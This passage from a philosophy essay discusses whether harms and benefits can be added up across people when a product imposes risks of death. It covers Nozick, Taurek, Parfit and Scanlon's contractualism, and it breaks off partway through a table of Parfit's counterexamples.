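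The theory also can't ignore small risks, because many of them together make a large one. Nozick notes that each act may be too safe to worry anyone while the whole collection is frightening. Banning every act would be needlessly strict, so somebody has to choose which ones to allow. Mining and trains may endanger a passer-by as much as compulsory Russian roulette with enough empty chambers does, and a society might allow the mines and trains because they are valuable enough. Nozick sees that judging what is valuable enough requires a central authority, which his imagined society without a state doesn't have. In a footnote he suggests that a better theory might not start from probabilities, but says no satisfactory one exists.

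### Payment, fear and death

Nozick has two main objections to letting people cross each other's boundaries as long as they pay for the damage. One is that this divides the gains unfairly. Suppose a factory owner would pay up to $1,000 for permission to disturb a neighbour, who would accept anything over $200. If the owner may act first and pay later, $200 covers the damage and the owner keeps all the gain. If they had negotiated first, they might have agreed on $600.

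The other is fear. Someone who hears that a stranger broke an arm in a fall and collected $2,000 may think the stranger did well out of it. But if someone tells you that they may break your arm next month, and will pay you $2,000 if they do, you will probably spend the month jumping at noises. Payment to the person whose arm gets broken does nothing for everyone else who spent the month afraid. Nozick concludes that the public has an interest in banning acts that people fear even when they know compensation will follow. (Temporary loss of a car, with full compensation, is not one of them.)

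Fear is a somewhat unreliable basis for a right. Nozick wonders whether people who grew up amid random assaults would stop being afraid, in which case the explanation wouldn't be deep. In another footnote he asks whether the person imposing a risk could hand out tranquillisers. And a manufacturer who keeps a danger secret causes no fear, but surely the secrecy doesn't make imposing the risk more acceptable.

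Nozick doesn't want to ban every act that crosses a person's boundaries without prior consent, because sometimes nobody can tell in advance who the victim will be, or finding out would cost more than the activity is worth. For risky acts he sets out three policies: ban the act, allow it if the actor compensates the people it actually harms, or allow it if the actor compensates everyone exposed to the risk.

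Compensating only the people harmed seems inadequate when the harm is death, since the money arrives too late. Nozick suggests a partial solution in which the actor owes money to each victim's estate and people can sell their claims while they are alive. If each victim's estate would receive $1 million in the shifted-risk version, a person facing a 1 in 100 risk of death could sell their claim for at most $10,000. Everyone exposed could spend that money, including the hundred or so who later die. Nozick concedes that the payment doesn't fully compensate those who die, but he thinks each person might find the arrangement reasonably satisfactory beforehand.

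Nozick also discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Charles Fried, who thought people would agree to let each other impose "normal" risks of death in exchange for the freedom to do the same. This is a natural justification for driving. Nozick objects that children who die in accidents never got to impose such risks on anyone. The 10,000 outsiders have a similar objection if they never do anything comparably dangerous to the ten million.

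### Do the sums come back?

Nozick says that a society should presumably permit polluting activities whose benefits exceed their costs. This is very close to premise (4), but he also wants the people who benefit to compensate the people who suffer. Noisy flights may continue if air passengers gain more than the airport's neighbours lose, and the passengers should then pay for the neighbours' soundproofing and any remaining fall in the value of their homes. Requiring compensation is a real improvement on requiring only that total benefits exceed total costs, but it works for noise because money can make up for noise.

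Railton (1985) argues in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* that natural rights theories in the tradition of John Locke fail in two opposite ways. Applied strictly to pollution, they restrict much of the freedom their supporters want to protect. But they may also be too lax about unwanted risks that end up damaging nobody's property. Railton thinks the obvious repairs create more problems than they solve.

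Barbara Fried makes a more general version of the complaint in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012). She points out that imposing a risk and causing a harm are the same conduct seen at different times. A motorist who drives carefully at 25 miles per hour and hits a child did just what thousands of others did that day. A rule for motorists can rely only on what they know before they set off, and nearly every useful activity carries some risk, so a right against harm can't separate good risks from bad ones. Rights theorists therefore add a duty of care, but Fried says they either leave its content unstated or define it by weighing costs and benefits in some way. She calls Nozick's discussion a "particularly spectacular train wreck" because it confuses which acts to prohibit with whom to compensate afterwards.

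Lercher (2007), in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, defends a right only against risks imposed negligently, recklessly or intentionally. This avoids prohibiting ordinary activities, but it raises Fried's question about what makes a risk negligent.

The most developed reply comes from McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, who accepts that we have a right against all imposed risks of harm but denies that the right is absolute. If I need a little of your medicine to save my life while you are on holiday, I may take it, but I owe you compensation. This suggests that you had a right and I permissibly infringed it. Following Judith Jarvis Thomson, McCarthy holds that an infringement is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. The burden of a risk is the harm discounted by its probability, so very little good is needed to justify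 driving past someone's house, while perhaps no amount could justify heavily exposing them to radiation.

A Sunday drive and a game of Russian roulette could give equal pleasure and impose the same one-in-a-million risk. McCarthy thinks intentions may explain why only the game seems wrong, since the driver doesn't want the danger.

This is a plausible picture of ordinary risks, but it leaves open whether we should compare the good with the burden on one person or with the combined burden on everyone exposed. In the shifted-risk version, if each beneficiary again gains the equivalent of five hours of life, the total benefit is about 14,000 times one exposed person's burden, but only about 1.4 times the burden on all 10,000. McCarthy leans towards adding the burdens. He describes someone who can dump a chemical either in a pond, giving one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, or in a river,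 giving each of a million people a one in a million risk. He thinks that if dumping it in the pond is wrong, so is dumping it in the river. The natural explanation is that the million people's rights combine into a stronger constraint. If so, rights must be added together, as benefits are, to remain an effective constraint as the total benefit grows.

McCarthy, citing Thomson, mentions another possible condition, that at least one person must gain more than the right-holder loses. This would rule out the shifted risk, since nobody gains more than five hours. It would allow a one in a million risk of death, which reduces a person's expected lifespan by about 21 minutes. But it would also allow someone to impose that risk on 100 million outsiders, with the same 100 expected deaths as before.

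Fried is right that summing across people returns, but she uses "aggregation" for almost any weighing across people, including sums that give extra weight to the worse off. She excludes weights so large that they work as side constraints. A rule that demands a benefit far greater than the burden is still much stricter than premise (4). Other standards don't compare totals. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, discusses laws that require "feasible risk reduction", meaning that people must reduce a risk as far as they can without ending the activity. This standard gives regulators something to enforce, but Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner object that it has no defensible moral basis.

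### Asking the people at risk

Nozick's theory is clearest about the version with known victims. He sometimes lets people act first and compensate victims later, because they can't find or reach the victims beforehand. Here the manufacturer knows who the 100 people are and can't compensate them once they are dead. On his theory, the activity is therefore wrong without their consent, whether it benefits ten million people or a billion. Nozick would allow it with their consent, because he thinks people may permit others to do anything to them, including killing them, unless they owe it to someone else not to. Locke disagreed about killing. In practice, hardly anyone would accept certain death so that strangers could have a slightly better product.

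Whether shifting a risk violates rights is less clear because Nozick sets no probability threshold, but a 1 in 100 risk of death is large enough to frighten most people, and the 10,000 are a definite group who could be asked for their consent. They also wouldn't owe compensation for prohibiting the risk. Nozick thinks that people who ban an ordinary activity for their own protection, such as driving by someone with epilepsy, may owe that person compensation. But he denies that a factory's neighbours owe the manufacturer anything if they stop it from using an unusually dangerous process.

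Consent would greatly change the shifted-risk version. The beneficiaries can afford to compensate the exposed group, and anyone who accepted their offer would be much like a worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay. Each person would then judge the activity good for themselves, so its defence would no longer depend on adding up benefits and harms across people.

It isn't always obvious whether someone has consented. *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982) considers reactors, dams and laboratories that hold virulent organisms, and asks when a person has "accepted" or "assumed" a risk and when somebody else has imposed it. Living near a reactor is weak evidence of acceptance if the resident arrived first or can't afford to leave. Ignorance matters too. Nozick says that you are using people as a means if they would refuse to deal with you once they knew your purposes, even if you pay them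 enough to agree. A manufacturer that hides the size of a danger seems to do the same to people who accept the danger as a result.

If 9,999 people accept the offer and one refuses, a strict side constraint lets that holdout stop the project, unless the others can find a way to keep the holdout out of danger. Someone might refuse out of fear or to get a higher price. When millions of people are exposed, unanimous agreement is unattainable. McCarthy would excuse people from seeking consent when asking is unduly onerous and the good is great enough. But asking becomes more onerous as the number of people in danger grows, so the excuse is easiest to claim for the hazards that threaten the most people. Those hazards would have to meet a higher standard of benefit to compensate, and McCarthy leaves how high that standard should be largely to intuition.

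## Taurek: whether the number of people matters

A rule that requires more benefit from a hazard when it endangers more people is based on the assumption that many deaths are worse than a few. The philosopher John Taurek rejected even this assumption in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977).

Taurek borrowed a case from Philippa Foot. You own the whole supply of a drug, and six strangers will die without it. Five of them need a fifth of the supply each. The sixth, whom Taurek calls David, needs all of it. You have made no promises to any of them. Most people think it is obvious that you should save the five, because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek thinks you may save David instead. He gives several arguments for this, and a reader who rejects one could still accept another.

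### Taurek's arguments

Suppose the drug belongs to David. Taurek imagines telling him that he ought to give it up because five deaths are a far worse thing than one. David could reply, "Worse for whom?" Losing the drug would be worse for David, even though his keeping it would be worse for each of the five. He wrongs nobody by taking his own medicine, and if the five took it from him by force, they would be murderers. Taurek then adds the principle that if David may put his own survival first, anyone without special obligations may also put David's survival first. So if the drug is yours, you may give it to David.

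Many people think you may keep your own arm rather than sacrifice it to save a stranger's life. If they are right, this principle implies that a bystander who could save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, and who would lose nothing either way, may save the arm. Taurek accepts this surprising consequence. He allows that he would spare the person with more to lose if the difference in losses were great enough, but he thinks the person with less to lose ought to want that too.

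In another argument, Taurek supposes that the drug is yours and that you know and like David. He expects many readers to agree that you may save David instead of the five, although liking him doesn't make his death any worse than a stranger's. Taurek argues that a mere preference could not override a real duty to save five lives. If you had contracted to deliver the drug to the five, or if you were an army doctor and they were your soldiers, liking David wouldn't release you from your duty. Since you do seem free to save David here, Taurek concludes that you never had a duty to save the five.

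Taurek also questions what it means to call five deaths worse than one. He thinks that anyone who calls one outcome simply worse than another must accept that everyone should prefer the other. But David isn't morally deficient for preferring to live. Taurek therefore won't call the five deaths worse unless he can say for whom or for what purpose.

Taurek's best-known argument is against adding up different people's losses. If a fire threatens six equally valuable objects, and you can rescue five from one room or one from another, you take the five because together they are worth five times as much to you. Taurek says he can't think of people like that. He cares about what losing an arm means to the person who loses it, and if five people die, none of them loses more because the other four die too. Similarly, many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine. He thinks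 it would be contemptible for these people to ask one person to accept a severe pain so that each of them could avoid a slight one, on the grounds that there are many of them.

Taurek's argument resembles C.S. Lewis's point about toothaches, and it is right that each person feels only their own pain. Five people's pains are therefore not one enormous pain, but the number of people in pain could still matter. Chapman (2012), in *Counting the Numbers Fairly*, distinguishes reducing the number of people who suffer a given pain from reducing the pain of one person who suffers five times as much. We could have good reason to do both.

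### Flipping a coin

If all six people were strangers, Taurek says he would flip a coin, giving the drug to the five on heads and to David on tails. Everyone would then have an equal chance of survival, which he thinks best expresses his equal concern for each of them. He would also flip a coin if there were fifty people on one side and one on the other.

Many philosophers have read Taurek as saying that everybody must flip a coin. Doggett (2014), in *What Would Taurek Do?*, argues that this is a misreading. Taurek asks what one *should* do but then says what he *would* do, and his arguments support only the conclusion that you may save either group. If you may give the drug to a friend, you can't have a general duty to give everyone a chance first. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, also find that Taurek argues for something weaker than a rule of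 equal chances. Doggett cites Frances Kamm's report that Taurek first became interested in the problem when he faced a conflict among his own children. A parent who settles such a conflict with a counting rhyme does nothing wrong.

Jens Timmermann has proposed a different lottery, which in effect picks one of the six people at random and saves that person's whole group.

| Procedure | Chance for each of the five | Chance for David | Average number saved |
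|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Pick one of the six people | 5/6 | 1/6 | 4.3 |
| Flip a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |

On average, two more people die if we flip the coin than if we save the five outright. With fifty people against one, about twenty-five more would die. Derek Parfit, replying to Taurek the following year in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), saw some reason to give David a chance. He points out that when you can save only one of two strangers, flipping a coin saves just as many people as choosing does, and is fairer. But the case for flipping can be outweighed. It would be a mistake to flip a coin between one person's life and another's arm, and Parfit thinks it would also be a mistake to flip one between David and the five. It is David's bad luck that so many other people need the drug, but making more depend on luck would only transfer the bad luck to somebody else.

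### Parfit's replies

Parfit thinks David's permission to save himself is "agent-relative", meaning that it depends on who is acting. David may keep the drug because he would otherwise lose his own life. You won't lose yours by giving the drug to the five, so you don't have the same excuse. Likewise, I may be allowed to save my arm rather than your life, but that doesn't allow a bystander with nothing to lose to make the same choice. Parfit says that Taurek never discusses agent-relative permissions, and that he can think of nobody else who accepts Taurek's view of them. This reply seems decisive against the argument from David's own choice, because we let people keep their arms on the ground that giving one up is a lot to ask, and that reason doesn't apply to the bystander.

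His reply about friendship depends on how close the friend is. If you like David only a little, we can deny that you may let five people die to save him. If you love him, losing him would be terrible for you, and that loss could plausibly override a duty to strangers. Contracts and military duties may bind people even when they require great sacrifice, but they are special obligations, and a general duty to rescue strangers needn't be as strict.

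Parfit also argues that someone can prefer the worse of two outcomes without moral failing if the better one would require too great a sacrifice from them. David can therefore admit that five deaths are worse than one and still hope that you save him.

At some points Taurek seems to go further and suggest that no outcome is ever simply worse than another. Parfit objects that we would then have no reason to prevent even an outcome that was worse for everyone. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, offers Taurek a way out of this. He can say that one outcome is better than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody, a principle that he reportedly accepted in conversation. Suppose you could save Aaron and Alex with half a dose each, or Betty with a whole dose. Muñoz gives each outcome a separate score for each person, with 1 for survival and 0 for death:

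- Save Aaron and Alex: (1, 1, 0)
- Save only Aaron and waste the rest: (1, 0, 0)
- Save Betty: (0, 0, 1)

One outcome is better than another only if it scores higher for at least one person and lower for nobody. Saving both Aaron and Alex is therefore better than saving only Aaron. But saving Betty is neither better nor worse than either of those options.

This looks odd, because if two people are equally tall, anyone taller than one of them is taller than the other. But Muñoz thinks similar patterns are familiar from other choices. You might have no preference between a coffee and a tea, prefer a slightly hotter coffee to the first one, and still have no preference between the hotter coffee and the tea. Enough improvements to the coffee would eventually make you prefer it to the tea, though, whereas Taurek thinks that saving even a hundred people is no better than saving one. Muñoz thinks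 the view is so strange because Taurek never trades one person's loss against other people's gains.

In *Don't Count on Taurek*, Cohen defends Michael Otsuka's further objection that scepticism about numbers leads to inconsistent choices. Muñoz replies that Otsuka's argument depends on the assumption that a serious harm to one person is worse than a clearly lesser harm to another. Taurek would reject this assumption, since he doesn't think a stranger's death is simply worse than someone else's loss of an arm. This view protects him from the charge of inconsistency, but many people will find it harder to believe than the claim that numbers don't count.

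Parfit's main target is the argument about sums. He asks us to imagine one person who decides that fifty minor headaches would be worse than a single migraine. This makes sense, and one way to explain it is that the fifty headaches involve a greater sum of suffering. If fifty people each had one of these headaches, and the headaches were about equally bad, there would be about as much suffering as before. Nobody would feel all of it, but the person with fifty headaches never feels them all at once either. Parfit asks why someone who thinks a sum of suffering must be felt by one person doesn't also think it must be felt at one time. If it had to be felt at one time, a lifetime of headaches would contain no more suffering than one headache.

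Taurek could give up this factual claim and argue instead that even if fifty people's headaches contain more suffering, the extra suffering doesn't make the outcome worse. He presents his view as a natural extension of a more common belief, that we should spare one person a great harm rather than spare many people small ones. Parfit replies that people can hold this belief for other reasons, such as concern for whoever would be worst off, and still think that numbers matter when the harms are equal.

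Taurek rejected Parfit's criticism in a reply published in 2021, after his death. He suspected that the sum was a metaphysical fiction and that pain and suffering can't be added across people. *Each Counts for One* (Muñoz 2024) reports that the reply expresses similar doubts about collective beauty, skill and talent. Talent is a good example for Taurek, because ten mediocre pianists don't amount to one great one. But a town that needs ten piano teachers still has a reason to want all ten, and a rescuer who cares about each of five people seems to have a similar reason to want all five to live.

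### Does equal concern require counting?

Parfit and Taurek both end their papers by appealing to equality, but they reach opposite conclusions. Parfit writes, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Taurek had compared a policy of saving the larger group to one of saving people with high IQs first, and doubted that either showed equal concern for everyone's survival.

Muñoz thinks that neither Parfit nor Taurek can win the argument by appealing to equality, and uses voting rules to explain why. Suppose you can save either Al or both Bob and Cait, and each of the three votes for their own rescue. Majority rule favours Bob and Cait. It treats the three as equals because only the number of votes for each option matters, so nothing would change if two voters swapped names. Parfit's view works like this when everyone has the same amount at stake. Taurek's is more like a unanimity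 rule, under which no group can outvote even one opponent. Swapping names makes no difference under that rule either, because everyone has the same veto. The two rules differ over whether one more vote must break a tie. Kamm and T.M. Scanlon have argued for counting numbers on the basis that it must, but Muñoz denies that equality requires this. A two-thirds majority rule also treats voters equally, and under that rule one more vote often changes nothing.

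Muñoz shows that Parfit's slogan is not a proof, but Muñoz does not defend Taurek's conclusion, calling it extreme, "bordering on incredible". Muñoz conjectures that no argument from neutral premises will settle the dispute.

One could instead argue that fairness favours the larger group. Muñoz discusses a version of this argument by Nien-hê Hsieh, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman, in which a commander can send armour to an outpost with one soldier or to another with five. Any soldier without armour will die. Ideally all six would get armour, but since that is impossible, Hsieh and his colleagues think the commander should come as close as possible to an equal distribution by sending it to the five.

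Whether this is closer to equality depends on how we measure it. Larry Temkin's measure adds up the differences between every pair of people. There are five unequal pairs whether one of the six soldiers gets armour or five do, so neither distribution is more equal. A more recent version of the argument uses the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality based on each person's share of the total. It is 5/6 if one soldier has all the protection and 1/6 if five share it equally, where 0 is perfect equality. On this measure, fairness gives us a reason to save the five that doesn't depend on adding up people's losses. It also explains why a coin flip seems more reasonable when the groups are nearly the same size. With 100 people against 101, the coefficient is about 0.5 whichever group we save, so we may as well give everyone an equal chance.

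But leaving all six soldiers to die would also treat them equally, so the argument needs a separate concern for saving people. And someone who doesn't already think numbers matter has little reason to prefer the Gini coefficient to Temkin's measure. Muñoz argues against Hsieh and his colleagues that a preference for spreading benefits widely goes beyond the idea that people matter equally. His objection seems to apply here too.

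### When nobody knows who is in which group

Barnett (2025), in *Save the Five*, tries to persuade Taurek's followers with a premise they can hardly reject, that we should raise a person's chance of survival whenever doing so makes nobody else worse off. Suppose six people are about to be stranded, five on a larger island and one on a smaller one. A die roll yesterday decided who will be alone, but you don't know the result. You have one ship and must choose an island now. Sending it to the larger island gives each of the six a 5/6 chance of survival, and sending it to the smaller one gives each a 1/6 chance.

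Barnett breaks this choice into six smaller ones. For person 1, you can press a button that saves them only if the die landed on 1, or a button that saves them only if it didn't. You should obviously press the second button, since it gives them the better chance and makes no difference to the others. The same is true for persons 2 to 6. Pressing the better button for all six has the same effect as sending the ship to the larger island, so you save the larger group by doing your best for each person in turn.

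Taurek made a similar point himself. He imagined islanders who jointly own an evacuation ship and don't know where they will be when the volcano erupts. They could all agree in advance to save the larger group, because this policy gives each of them the best chance, and Taurek doesn't object to considering numbers in this way. But if most of the islanders live permanently in the north and a few live in the south, the southerners know that the policy would sacrifice them, so they have no such reason to agree to it.

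So Taurek can accept Barnett's conclusion when nobody knows who is where, but deny that it holds once the rescuer finds out. Barnett doubts that finding out could make so much difference. Suppose you learn that the person on the smaller island comes second in an alphabetical list of the six. It is hard to believe that learning this, or the person's name, would cancel your duty to save the other five. Knowing a great deal about all six lives might make a difference, but then Taurek's view would not apply to ordinary rescues of strangers, which are the cases he had in mind.

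Barnett assumes that only the rescuer's knowledge matters, which Taurek might dispute. It would be strange to tell someone who has always lived in the south that, given what you knew, they were probably a northerner, so your policy gave them the best chance. Barnett's argument is more convincing when the people in danger know no more about their position than the rescuer does, which is often true of people who use a risky product.

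### The deaths no longer add up either

Taurek's view undermines premise (3) of the benefit-outweighs-harm defence, that total benefits exceed total harms. In the known-victims version, if each of the ten million beneficiaries again gains the equivalent of five hours of life, their gains total about 5,700 years, compared with the 4,000 years lost by 100 people who each lose forty. Taurek would object that nobody gains 5,700 years. Each beneficiary gains only five hours, and that is a poor justification to offer someone who is about to die.

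But nobody loses 4,000 years either. If the beneficiaries' gains can't be added together, neither can the victims' losses. A critic who relies on Taurek can therefore object no more strongly to a product that kills 100 or 100,000 people than to one that kills a single person.

The implication is a little narrower than it sounds, because Taurek can still object to additional deaths in some comparisons:

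| Choice | By the plain total | On Taurek's view |
|---|---|---|
| A plant that kills 100 people in one town, or a plant that kills one person in another | The second is better | Neither is better |
| A plant that kills 100 people, or a modified plant that kills only one of the same 100 | The second is better | The second is better, since 99 people gain and nobody loses |
| A 1 in 100 risk of death for 20,000 people in one town, or for 10,000 people in another | The second is better | Neither is better |
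| A 1 in 10,000 risk of death for ten million people, or a 1 in 100,000 risk for the same people | The second is better | The second is better, since everyone's prospects improve |

The comparisons assume that the options are otherwise alike. Taurek can therefore recommend a safety measure that saves some of the victims and burdens nobody. Most safety measures do burden someone, though. Suppose a safeguard would save 99 of the 100 known victims, but somebody outside the group would die installing it. Taurek would not count the numbers as a reason to install it.

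Shared risk is easier for Taurek to handle, because the number of deaths affects everyone's prospects. With 100 expected deaths among the ten million, each person loses about three and a half hours of expected life from the risk and gains five from the product. With 1,000 expected deaths, each person loses about thirty-five hours. Everyone can then object on their own behalf, just as every islander can object in advance to a policy of saving the smaller group. This doesn't help with shifted risk. The 10,000 outsiders are like the southerners, since they already know they are on the losing side. Each of them can object to a 1 in 100 risk of death, but the objection is no stronger if another 10,000 people face the same danger.

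Taurek was writing about rescue, but he also recognises rights against being harmed, since he says the five would be murderers if they attacked David and took his drug. A critic could therefore combine his view with Nozick's and say that a plant may not kill even one person without consent. This would condemn the plant that kills one person just as firmly as the plant that kills 100, and it would not help a regulator who has to choose between two dangerous ways of supplying a town with something essential.

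Muñoz describes a more moderate version of Taurek's view, in which numbers count once one side's total exceeds the other's by a large enough margin. On this version, 100 deaths would be worse than one. Muñoz states it for harms of equal size, but if we extended it to unequal ones, the small benefits would count again too. Suppose the margin were 2,000 years of life. The product's benefits exceed its harms by only about 1,700 years, so the total would not decide the case. With twenty million beneficiaries instead of ten million, the difference would be about 7,400 years, and the total would favour the product. Someone who wants to add up the 100 deaths, but not the millions of five-hour gains, needs a reason to treat the two differently.

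## Scanlon: justifying a principle to each person

T.M. Scanlon, a philosopher at Harvard, developed a theory called contractualism that might supply such a reason. He set it out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this theory, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The people a product will kill can object to a principle that permits it. Each user can object to a principle that forbids it, but only by pointing to the few hours they personally would lose. Scanlon compares these objections one person at a time, so the users can't pool theirs.

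Like Rawls, Scanlon wants rules that are justifiable to everyone, but he doesn't use the veil of ignorance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, people in Scanlon's theory know who they are and what they stand to lose. They take other people's losses into account because they want to be able to justify themselves to those people, not because they might turn out to be one of them.

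### How reasonable rejection works

Suppose a baker wants to run a noisy mixer from four in the morning, directly below a tenant's bedroom. In its simplest form, the test has four steps:

1. State a principle that would permit the act, such as "bakers may make as much noise as they need at any hour".
2. Find the strongest complaint that any one person has against it. Here it is the tenant's, who would lose sleep every night.
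3. Do the same for each alternative. A ban on noise before seven would ruin the baker's business. A rule that allows the early start if the baker puts rubber mounts under the mixer would cost the baker $200.
4. Compare the complaints. Someone can reasonably reject a principle if there is an alternative to which nobody has as strong a complaint.

The tenant can reject the first principle and the baker can reject the ban, because the strongest objection anyone has to the third rule is its $200 cost. But bearing a burden doesn't always give someone enough reason to reject a principle. If rubber mounts didn't exist, the tenant might have to put up with the noise, since the only alternative would be the ban, which would burden the baker more than the noise burdens the tenant.

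Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, says that "reasonably" refers only to what a person has sufficient reason to do, given the considerations that count in the context, though the word may look like a moral judgement. Here, those considerations are how living under a principle would affect each person. The tenant can't reject the first principle on the ground that the noise would be wrong, because we use the test to find out whether it would be.

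A principle applies to many people, and nobody can list them all in advance. Scanlon therefore considers what he calls generic reasons, the reasons anyone would typically have in a given position, such as that of a tenant or a patient. These reasons take into account the effects of living under a principle for years. One act of pollution might shorten each person's life by less than a minute, but thousands of such acts would shorten it by much more. A single person can complain about that whole loss, because all of it falls on them.

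These general effects also mean that the person with more at stake in a particular case doesn't always win. Derek Parfit imagined that Grey could give White an organ. Grey would lose a few years of life, and White would gain many more. If we compare only what each stands to lose, Grey seems to have a duty to give up the organ, but most people think Grey may keep it. Scanlon replies that everyone has a strong reason to want secure possession of their own organs. A principle that required Grey to give up the organ would also require White to hand it on as soon as somebody else needed it more. This reply is plausible, but it makes complaints much harder to measure than years of life. Scanlon admits that judgements of this kind can seem less clear than the moral conclusions they are meant to explain.

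Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, calls the rule against pooling complaints the individualist restriction. Under this rule, each objection to a principle must rest on a single person's own reasons. Zhang points out that people therefore can't strengthen their own complaint by mentioning that many others will suffer too, and that several people can't combine their complaints into a bigger one. But a complaint doesn't have to be about well-being. Suppose the grass in a park will survive if only a few people walk on it, and a rule reserves that privilege for members of one race. Someone could object to the disrespect in this rule even if the only alternative were to keep everybody off the grass.

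### Jones and the football match

In Scanlon's best-known example, electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. It has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon asks whether the station should free him now, and whether the answer depends on how many people are watching.

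If we add up the losses, whether we should free Jones depends on how many people are watching. Suppose an hour of his pain is as bad as ten million interruptions. Freeing him then causes the smaller total loss if a million people are watching, but the larger one if a hundred million are.

Under contractualism, we compare individuals' complaints against each principle. Jones can object to a principle that lets the station wait because he would suffer an hour of severe pain. A viewer can object to a principle that requires an immediate rescue because they would miss fifteen minutes of football, which is a weaker complaint. More viewers would add more complaints of the same size without making any of them stronger. So the station must free Jones immediately, however many people are watching.

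Most people share this verdict, and they don't have to be contractualists to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules that would have the best results, would also free Jones. The example is therefore better evidence against judging each act by its total results than against every theory on which totals matter.

Scanlon now thinks he explained the example badly. He holds that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision, and that relevance depends on how people are related as well as on how much they stand to lose. If the viewers have paid the station for an uninterrupted match, it has good reason to schedule maintenance for a time when few people are watching, so the number of viewers matters to that decision. But the station has no obligation to keep the match on if doing so would leave Jones in agony,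 no matter how many viewers it would otherwise owe this to. This fits how we ordinarily think about promises, which also lapse in an emergency. However, Scanlon has to treat relevance as a broadly moral question, so his theory explains less than it first appeared to.

### Can one more person break a tie?

The restriction gives the right answer about Jones but seems to give the wrong one when the losses are equal. Suppose the tide is rising around five people on one rock and one person on another, and a rescuer has time to reach only one rock. All six have an equally strong complaint against being left to drown, so the rescuer seems free to flip a coin, as Taurek would. To avoid this result, Scanlon adapted an argument from Frances Kamm.

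Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, describes a smaller version of the case with named people. If Alan is on one rock and Bob is on the other, the rescuer may save either. If Christine is also on Bob's rock and the rescuer may still save either group, she can complain that the rescuer is deciding just as if she weren't there, which gives her life no weight. Alan's and Bob's claims balance, and hers breaks the tie. Scanlon thought this complaint satisfied the individualist restriction because it concerns how the principle treats Christine herself. Similarly, if five people are on one rock, the claim of one balances that of the person on the other rock, and the claim of any of the remaining four breaks the tie.

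Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that this argument tacitly combines different people's claims. Bob's and Christine's claims to be saved are each exactly as strong as Alan's, so either one alone only ties with his. Christine's claim can outweigh Alan's only when Bob's is on the same side, and that means weighing two people's claims together against one. Brooks notes that if Otsuka is right, Scanlon fails in these cases to provide the clear alternative to utilitarianism that he promised.

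Rahul Kumar replies that Alan's and Bob's reasons neutralise each other and leave only Christine's, so nobody has to add reasons together. Doggett finds this very odd. If Alan's danger cancelled the reason to save Bob, there would be no reason to save either of them when only they were in danger. The cancelling must therefore happen only when Christine is in danger too, and it is hard to see why her danger would remove the reason to save Bob. Kamm prefers to say that the reasons balance but remain reasons. This is more natural, but it still leaves two reasons for going to one rock and one for going to the other, so Otsuka's objection applies again.

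Critics also object to Christine's complaint directly. Doggett says that her presence does make a difference on Taurek's view, because a rescuer who goes to Bob's rock has to take her as well. Timmermann's weighted lottery would also give her life some weight. Scanlon answers that her danger is a reason to *save* her, not to enter her in a draw. Zhang also objects that her complaint would be no stronger even if a billion people were on her rock, but most of us think the case for saving the larger group grows with its size.

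Doggett gives another case, where the tie-breaker is minor. You can save either Fred or George from death. George needs slightly less medicine, so if you save him, you can use the rest to save Helga's finger. If any additional claim breaks a tie, you must save George, but both Kamm and Doggett think you may save Fred. Kamm thinks this is because it would be disrespectful to deny Fred his chance of life for the sake of a finger. Doggett replies that Helga also has something serious to lose, and that somebody will die whatever you do. The tie-breaking argument therefore needs a rule about how big a loss must be to break a tie, and Doggett suspects that people call a loss "big enough" only when they have already decided that it should break the tie.

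Scanlon was never very satisfied with this part of his book, and he has now conceded Otsuka's point. He calls it a mistake to compare only the strongest complaint on each side. When Alan decides whether to reject a principle that requires saving the larger group, he must weigh both Bob's reason and Christine's. Reasons often add up in one person's deliberation. A father might stay late at work if only his wife wanted help, or if only his daughter wanted him to hear her practise, but go home if both wanted him there. Alan's reason and Bob's balance each other, which leaves Christine's, so Alan can't reasonably reject the principle.

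It is harder to show that the rescuer *must* save the larger group. Suppose W, X, Y and Z are on one rock and A, B and C are on the other, and W wants to reject a principle that allows the rescuer to save the three. W can't add the reasons of X, Y and Z to W's own, because they belong to other people. But if the rescuer has to save the four, X, Y and Z will live, and Scanlon thinks this reduces the burden of W's rejection. Their reasons balance those of A, B and C, which leaves W's unopposed. Each of the four can make the same argument, so a rescuer who saves the three wrongs all four.

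This gives the right answer, and every complaint in it belongs to one person. Otsuka could fairly respond that Scanlon now combines complaints when he works out how bad it would be to reject the principle. Zhang's distinction between two levels may help. The individualist restriction limits the reasons anyone can give for or against a principle, but it doesn't rule out a principle that requires rescuers to count people, provided individuals have good reasons of their own to want one. A defender of such a principle still has to say what those reasons are, and can't cite the size of the larger group as one of them.

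### Parfit's counterexamples

Parfit thought the restriction also failed when one person has much more to lose than anyone else, which is where it had seemed most useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three of his cases, in which doctors can help either a patient called Blue or a larger group.

| What is at stake | Nobody gets treatment | The doctors do the most for Blue | The doctors treat the group |
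|---|---|---|---|
| Days of pain, Blue worse off | Blue 100, each other person 10 | Blue 0, each other person 10 | Blue 100, each other person 0 |
| Days of pain, all equally badly off | Everyone 100 | Blue 0, each other person 100 | Everyone 90, including Blue |
| Age at death, all equally badly off | Everyone 30 | Blue 70, each other person 30 | Everyone 35, including Blue |

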